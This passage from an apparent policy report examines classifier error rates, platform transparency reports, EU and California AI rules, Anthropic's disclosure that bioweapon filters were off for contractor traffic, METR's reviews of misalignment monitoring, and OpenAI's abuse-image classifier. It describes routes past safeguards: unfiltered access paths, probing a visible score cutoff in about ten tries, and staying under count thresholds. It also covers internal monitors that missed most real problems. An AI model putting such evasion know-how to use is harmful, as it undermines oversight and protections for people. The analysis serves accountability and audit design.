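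Facebook would score much higher by that definition. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automation accounted for 19.3 million of the 23.8 million posts and other non-advertising items that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. That is 81%, compared with the 52% recall it reported for the following six months. The 81% depends heavily on spam removals, which were almost half of the total and 99% automated. The automated share was 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement.

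Under TikTok's apparent definition, a platform's recall also rises when its human moderators find fewer violations. If TikTok's moderators had found half as many, its recall would have risen from 93.8% to about 97% with no change to the software. According to Social Media Today, TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and listed 3,738 in its August 2026 report. The share of removals made without human review rose slightly over the first half of 2026, to 94.1%, which could be due to better software or to fewer people looking for violations.

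YouTube's recall of 0.15% is so low that it probably isn't the share of violations its software caught. If it were, about 10,800 of every million items would have broken the rules, and the software would have caught 16 of them. A filter that never removed anything would have had the same accuracy of 98.9%. YouTube also reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative, excluding ads. If software had taken all of them and had caught only 0.15% of violations, about 17 billion items would have broken the rules in six months, or 36 for each of YouTube's monthly users in the EU. For ads, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%.

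Snapchat reported a precision of 94%, a recall of 95% and an accuracy of 84%. These figures can't all come from one sample, because with that precision and recall, accuracy can't be lower than about 90%. Snapchat may have averaged different systems or countries separately. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the company's February report on April 1. Companies have to keep every version public for at least five years, so outsiders can see what changed.

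Many platforms also failed to break the figures down by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages and X covered seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country. A country average can hide gaps between languages like those in the Swahili and Yoruba refusal tests.

### What outsiders and auditors can check

Platforms must also send the EU's public DSA Transparency Database a statement of reasons for each restriction they impose. Trujillo and colleagues compared these statements with the reports, because both should describe the same actions. For actions taken on a platform's own initiative under its terms of service, Facebook's two totals differed by about 7%. YouTube reported 30 million actions, excluding ads, but the database contained about 170,000. X reported 21 million, but the database contained none.

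Even a perfect match would not show whether the removals were right. The statements describe each decision but don't include the post itself, so a researcher can't relabel the posts and calculate precision.

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the result. The auditors have better access to the platforms' information than the public does. Zornetta (2026) calls these audits one of the DSA's most significant innovations, because critics had long seen transparency reports as closer to public relations than accountability.

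The audits have so far done little to clarify what the new error rates mean. The accounting firm EY finished its second audit of YouTube and Google's other large services on August 27, 2025. That audit covered the year ending May 31, a month before the common template took effect, so it can't support or undermine YouTube's 0.15% figure. The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had their first audit reports due in 2025 but had not published them by December, according to KPMG (2026).

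A later audit could establish how YouTube calculated its recall. But auditors judge whether a platform has met its legal duties, and the DSA sets no maximum error rate. A platform with very low recall could therefore pass the audit of this duty, as long as it measured and reported its recall properly.

Users can also take disputes to independent bodies. One of these reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which platforms had refused to remove reported hate speech, and overturned 70% of the decisions, according to Courthouse News. It overturned 83% of TikTok's. People bring only the decisions they think are wrong, so this rate doesn't contradict TikTok's reported recall. But it shows that TikTok missed some hate speech, which a recall figure based on its own findings could leave out.

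### Risk limits under the Code of Practice

The AI Act applies to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that these companies can follow to show they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risks (severe, large-scale harms) and lists four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

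A signatory must write a framework that sets out, for each of these four risks:

1. Measurable tiers of risk, defined at least partly by what a model can do, including one tier that the model hasn't reached.
2. How the company uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound.
3. A safety margin that allows for errors in the company's risk assessment and for safeguards that work less well than expected.

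Like the margins in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, this one applies to the judgement about the whole model, not to a classifier's cutoff.

A company can define a measurable risk tier without defining a measurable risk tolerance. Suppose a tier begins where a model helps novices complete 60% of the steps in a laboratory task. Anyone with the test could check whether a model had reached that tier. But the 60% threshold doesn't limit the yearly chance of a catastrophe, or the share of dangerous requests that may get through once the company adds safeguards. The Code also lets companies estimate risk in words such as "unlikely" instead of probabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use that option, and their frameworks give no maximum probability of catastrophic misuse.

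The EU's AI Office sees much more than the public does. Signatories give it their full framework and, normally before a release, a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. They publish only summaries for the public, and only if these help to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove details from these summaries that would weaken their safeguards or reveal trade secrets.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for these models through the AI Office, including against companies that didn't sign the Code. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office could ask for a classifier's cutoff and the tests behind it, but it would generally have to keep confidential answers secret.

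California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large AI developers must publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk and their safeguards, and can be fined up to $1 million for not following that framework. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It sets no limit on the probability of such an incident and requires no error rate for refusals.

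### Joining an error rate to a tolerance

The DSA doesn't require Meta to promise a minimum recall. If Meta had promised 90%, Facebook's recall of 52% would be a clear failure. Under the Code, an AI company can describe its risk tolerance in detail without giving a figure that could show the company had exceeded it.

A rule that required both could be short. Suppose a company had to state that its classifier would miss at most 1% of a defined class of harmful requests and wrongly block at most 0.1% of harmless ones. An auditor could test the first limit on 1,000 harmful requests the company had never seen. To pass at 95% confidence, as in the earlier example, the classifier could miss at most four. The auditor would test the second limit on ordinary traffic.

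The platforms' experience suggests that the resulting figures might not be comparable. Recall is hard to compare across platforms when Facebook seems to count violations that TikTok leaves out. The European Commission says the common template makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions, which may be true, at least where platforms count actions in the same way. Trujillo and colleagues recommend more explicit definitions and automatic checks before publication. A simple arithmetic check would have caught Snapchat's figures. Publishing the numbers of correct removals, wrongful removals, misses and harmless items left up would help more, because readers could then calculate the rates themselves.

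In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy objects more broadly that the DSA mostly requires counts of removals and appeals, which don't show whether the decisions were right. Davy attributes this to the Commission's 2020 consultation, which asked companies which figures they already published. The final list was very similar. Davy calls the accuracy indicators released so far "essentially meaningless". The common template partly answers this criticism by including precision and recall, but without definitions those numbers can still mean very little.

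Companies could also game a required error rate by choosing easy test cases or a denominator that makes the rate look low. They would have much less room to do this if the auditor drew the sample and had people label it independently. Sampling and labeling would be harder for weapons requests, which are rare and which few people are qualified to label.

Publishing error rates could also help attackers. They would learn little from an overall recall of 95%, but if a table listed 95% for German and 40% for Maltese, they would know to use Maltese. A company could give the breakdown by language to the regulator and publish only whether every language met a stated minimum. The public would then have to trust the regulator's check, but would at least know what the company had promised.

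## What outsiders could check in Anthropic's risk report and OpenAI's classifier report

An auditor who wants to check a refusal setting against a company's promise needs five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it should include | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| The stated tolerance | A number, with a unit and a period | Any failure, since no result would count as one |
| The cutoff and its change history | Each value, its dates, and the versions of the classifier and policy in use | A loosening between two tests |
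| Error rates on a known sample | Counts of misses and wrongful blocks, and who labelled the sample | A rate that looks low because of its denominator |
| Proof that the filter was running | A record of scores for every route to the model | Requests that the filter never scored |
| Access to test it | Permission to send requests the company hasn't seen | Mistakes in the company's own account |

The change history needs version numbers because retraining a classifier can change the score it gives the same request, so refusals can change even if the cutoff stays at 0.5. Error rates need counts because a percentage can combine cases that an auditor has to separate. For example, Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, included both correct and wrongful blocks.

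The EU requires large platforms to pay for yearly audits, but AI companies mostly decide how much of this evidence to publish. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a filter had not been running, and OpenAI published unusually detailed error rates for a classifier.

### 133 million exchanges without a filter

In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with bioweapon classifiers. Until April 2026, these classifiers screened none of the conversations on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14. According to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had this unscreened access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

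A flag meant only for Anthropic's internal use caused the gap by switching off both blocking and logging on the contractors' traffic. Because of the missing logs, no one could have found the gap from the classifiers' records. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of them could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

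The gap opened the same month Anthropic said its safeguards as a whole were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. It was still open in December 2025, when the company measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for its newest classifiers. That figure may have been right for the traffic it covered, but requests that never reach a classifier don't affect its measured error rates.

Suppose a share u of attackers reach the model by an unfiltered route, and the safeguards let through a share q of the others. The total share that gets through is

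u + (1 − u) × q.

In the earlier invented example, the company could let at most 1 attempt in 1,000 past its safeguards. If 1 attacker in 100 took a contractor's job to reach the model, at least 1% of attempts would get through, ten times the limit, even if the classifier never missed. A stricter cutoff lowers q but doesn't change u.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent through the platforms in those 11 months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Some of the 62 may have been false alarms, and the scan may have missed other high-risk transcripts. If Sonnet 5 saw only the human side of each conversation, it could have missed dangerous exchanges in which the human's messages looked harmless. That weakness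 had led Anthropic to build its exchange classifier.

Anthropic concluded that the risk from biological weapons was low but not negligible, after rating it "very low" in February, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The classifiers had been off for the contractors when Anthropic made the February rating. Anthropic's main worry was that other such gaps might exist, and thezvi agrees. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Both incidents suggest that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may have had access that bypassed them, rather than a jailbreak.

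Anthropic might have found the contractor gap early by comparing the number of answers its models wrote with the number its classifiers scored, since the missing traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day. But the flag would have counted the difference as internal use, and someone would still have had to ask why internal use was so high. A more reliable test would have been to send a known forbidden request through every route each day and confirm that the filter blocked and logged it. This test would have exposed the gap on the first day if the list of routes included the contractors' platforms.

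Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. The company has also extended its monitoring to most other internal work by agents. These steps address the same kind of mistake among its own staff, but they don't show that every contractor's request now reaches a classifier.

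#### How low is "low"?

The risk report contains more numbers than Anthropic's safety policy does. By thezvi's account, Anthropic puts the chance of a catastrophe from a new kind of biological weapon at up to 1 in 50 per decade, and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. It also gives a range for each of three steps:

- A well-resourced group tries to develop such a weapon: 1–10%.
- The attempt succeeds: 1–10%.
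- Someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident: 5–20% per decade.

Multiplying the ranges gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group, which matches the overall range if there are ten such groups. An outsider can therefore dispute a particular input, as thezvi does by arguing that a large country would be much more likely to try if it expected to succeed.

However, an outsider can't check the verdict against a tolerance, because "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, as thezvi notes, and the top of the range is 400 times the bottom. The upper estimate would contradict the verdict if "low" meant below 1 in 1,000 per decade, but the whole range would support it if "low" meant below 1 in 10. Similarly, readers know from the February correction that Anthropic now considers the earlier risk higher than it first said, but not how much higher.

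### What METR was allowed to see and publish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the risk report's section on misalignment. That section covers the chance that Anthropic's models will cause serious harm by pursuing aims the company didn't intend, for example by sabotaging its research. METR did not review refusal settings, but its experience shows how much an outside reviewer can establish with different levels of access.

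Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback.

Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples missing from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could not have known that it gave too favourable a view of the monitoring.

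The public version does describe some of the monitoring system's errors. AI monitors look for dangerous behaviour by agents inside Anthropic, and a second stage filters their alarms before people read about 50 cases a week. According to thezvi, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also discarded most of the real problems. If nearly all the alarms were false, people would have had to read about 9,000 cases a week without the second stage. How strictly the system filters alarms therefore depends on how many cases staff can read. If a company publishes the rates of both false alarms and missed problems, outsiders can see how many real problems it misses to stay within that limit.

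METR had much more access for two assessments in November, including a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But Anthropic believed those models had not crossed its early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation, and METR thought they might already have.

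The greater access did not let the public see more, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore knew which parts of the argument they couldn't check, but they had to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

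### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, including ones not on any list of known images. A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model and where it performs badly. This one also explains how OpenAI chose the version it launched. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST makes free moderation software and worked with OpenAI on the launch, so it isn't a neutral judge.

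OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated that switching to the new classifier would cut the number of flags by 48% and still catch about as many abusive images. Raising the existing tool's cutoff could have reduced flags by a similar amount, but the tool would probably then have missed more abuse. The comparison therefore suggests that the new classifier is better at distinguishing abusive images from others.

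If the old tool flagged 100 images, the new one would flag 52, including about the same number of abusive images. The percentage alone doesn't show how many innocent images either tool flags.

| Abusive images among the old tool's 100 flags | Wrongful flags, old tool | Wrongful flags, new tool | Precision, old tool | Precision, new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 47 | 5% | 10% |
| 25 | 75 | 27 | 25% | 48% |
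| 50 | 50 | 2 | 50% | 96% |

All three rows fit OpenAI's statement that the new flags were about twice as likely to be right, yet nine in ten flagged images would still be innocent in the first row and almost none in the last. The comparison also can't measure recall, because neither count would include an abusive image that both tools missed.

At fal, an early user that runs AI models for other developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At the video company invideo AI, another early user, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a ban is a different outcome from a confirmed image and the two companies' users may upload very different things. According to ROOST's account of the model card, precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

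#### What an overall recall would have hidden

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. It was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an image tagged as showing a Black child as one from another group. ROOST adds that the classifier was weaker on images of the youngest children.

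An overall figure could have hidden this almost completely. If a tenth of the test images had the Black tag and recall on the rest was 88%, overall recall would be about 85%. An update could then raise recall by 3 percentage points for the other groups, lower it by 20 for Black children, and still improve the overall figure.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The smallest sample that can produce a recall of 61.3% is 31 images, with 19 caught. Even with a sample that small, the true recall is unlikely to be above about 78%. The choice of test images is a more serious concern, because they came from past cases held by NCMEC and may not resemble the images people upload.

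OpenAI could lower the cutoff for everyone, which would catch more of the missed images but flag more innocent ones. Lowering it only for Black children would require software to guess a child's race, and would flag more of their families' innocent photos. Neither change would help much if the classifier can't tell abuse images of Black children from innocent ones, in which case it would need better training data. An auditor would need each group's false positive rate as well as its recall to find out whether the problem is the cutoff or the classifier's ability to tell the images apart.

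An outside auditor can't simply collect new images to test the classifier, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. Organisations that OpenAI approves can use the classifier for free and measure its precision on their own traffic by having reviewers check its flags. To measure recall, they would also need to know about the abuse it missed. OpenAI's model card calls for shared, independent testing of such tools, which would need the help of a body that can lawfully hold the images.

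#### A system card with less to check

OpenAI published much less about the safeguards on its image generator. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 1.09% of prompts designed to produce forbidden images succeeded with the larger of two models. The filters blocked another 21.9%, and the rest produced safe images. Excluding the prompts that produced safe images, the filters missed about 5%.

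The miss rates behind that average vary widely by category. The same calculation gives 0.6% for sexual content and 22% for a category covering violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. These are rough estimates, since some blocked prompts might have produced a safe image and the higher rate probably comes from only seven misses. The system card gives neither the cutoffs nor the rate at which harmless prompts are blocked. For the monitor that screens images for dangerous biology, OpenAI says only that recall and precision are "comparable" to those of its text monitors. Outsiders would need the text monitors' current figures to use that comparison.

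### Should companies publish their cutoffs?

The main argument for publishing settings is that a company can otherwise change them without telling the people affected. The public learned from a newspaper that Meta had lowered its cutoff for Palestinian comments to 25%. If Meta had published a history of its cutoffs, users could have asked about the change at once, and the Oversight Board could have seen how long the temporary settings lasted.

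Rodriguez and colleagues argue that organisations using someone else's classifier need its performance figures to decide where to set a cutoff and when to bring in a human reviewer. These organisations also need to know what kind of classifier they have. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some tools learn from real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimate. The combined tools can miss abuse in which the child's face isn't visible, and moving the cutoff may not fix that.

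A score cutoff by itself is of little use to attackers, although the usual objection to publication is that it helps them. Attackers who can't see the scores gain almost nothing from knowing that a service refuses at 0.5, because they can already tell from each refusal which side of the cutoff a request fell on. If they can see the scores, they can find the cutoff without the company publishing it. By repeatedly trying a request with a score halfway between the highest that passed and the lowest that failed, they could narrow it down to a thousandth of the scale in about ten tries. Hiding the scores is therefore more important than hiding the cutoff.

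Cutoffs that count events are more dangerous to publish. A person with 29 listed images would have known from Apple's planned limit of 30 matches that the system couldn't flag their account. If a chat service announced that it banned accounts after three flags, attackers would know to open a new account after two.

Detailed error rates can also help attackers by showing where a filter is weak. An offender could learn from OpenAI's model card which images are more likely to get past its classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues reply that hiding such weaknesses doesn't remove them, and that nobody can compare systems without disclosure. Their argument is strongest where publication leads a company to fix the weakness or its customers to add human review. It is weaker for a weapons classifier, because a single attacker might exploit a published weakness before the company fixes it.

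Companies also have self-interested reasons for secrecy. They fear criticism and legal liability, and the first to publish bears most of both. Critics can now attack OpenAI's 61.3% figure, while a competitor with a worse classifier can avoid comparison by publishing nothing. Requiring every provider to publish would remove that advantage. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers of advanced AI to engage external evaluators and to disclose test results, risks and incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic's own risk report had not, by August, had an external review requested by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the authority to ask for one.

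A company could publish error rates at its current cutoff without revealing scores. The public would learn more from these rates than from the cutoff itself, since a cutoff of 0.5 means little without the classifier. For weapons, the company could publish whether every category met a stated minimum and give the individual rates only to a reviewer. It could also delay details until it has fixed a weakness. Anthropic described the contractor gap four months after closing it. By then the information was no longer of much use to an attacker, but outsiders could still use it to question the February verdict.

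A delay before an audit gives a company time to rewrite its records. To make changes detectable, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of its settings log every day. It would add a long random number to the log before hashing it, so that nobody could guess the contents from the hash. If the company later gave an auditor an altered log, its hash would not match the published one. A match would prove that the log hadn't changed since that day, though not that its entries were true when the company wrote them.

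A confidential reviewer could check the entries by comparing them with the running system and sending test requests through every route. METR's two rounds of work suggest that the reviewer needs the underlying data as well as the company's report on it, and the right to disclose what the company has redacted. A reviewer of refusal settings would also need the right to publish a plain verdict on whether the measured error rates were within the stated tolerance. That verdict is possible only if the company has stated its tolerance in numbers.
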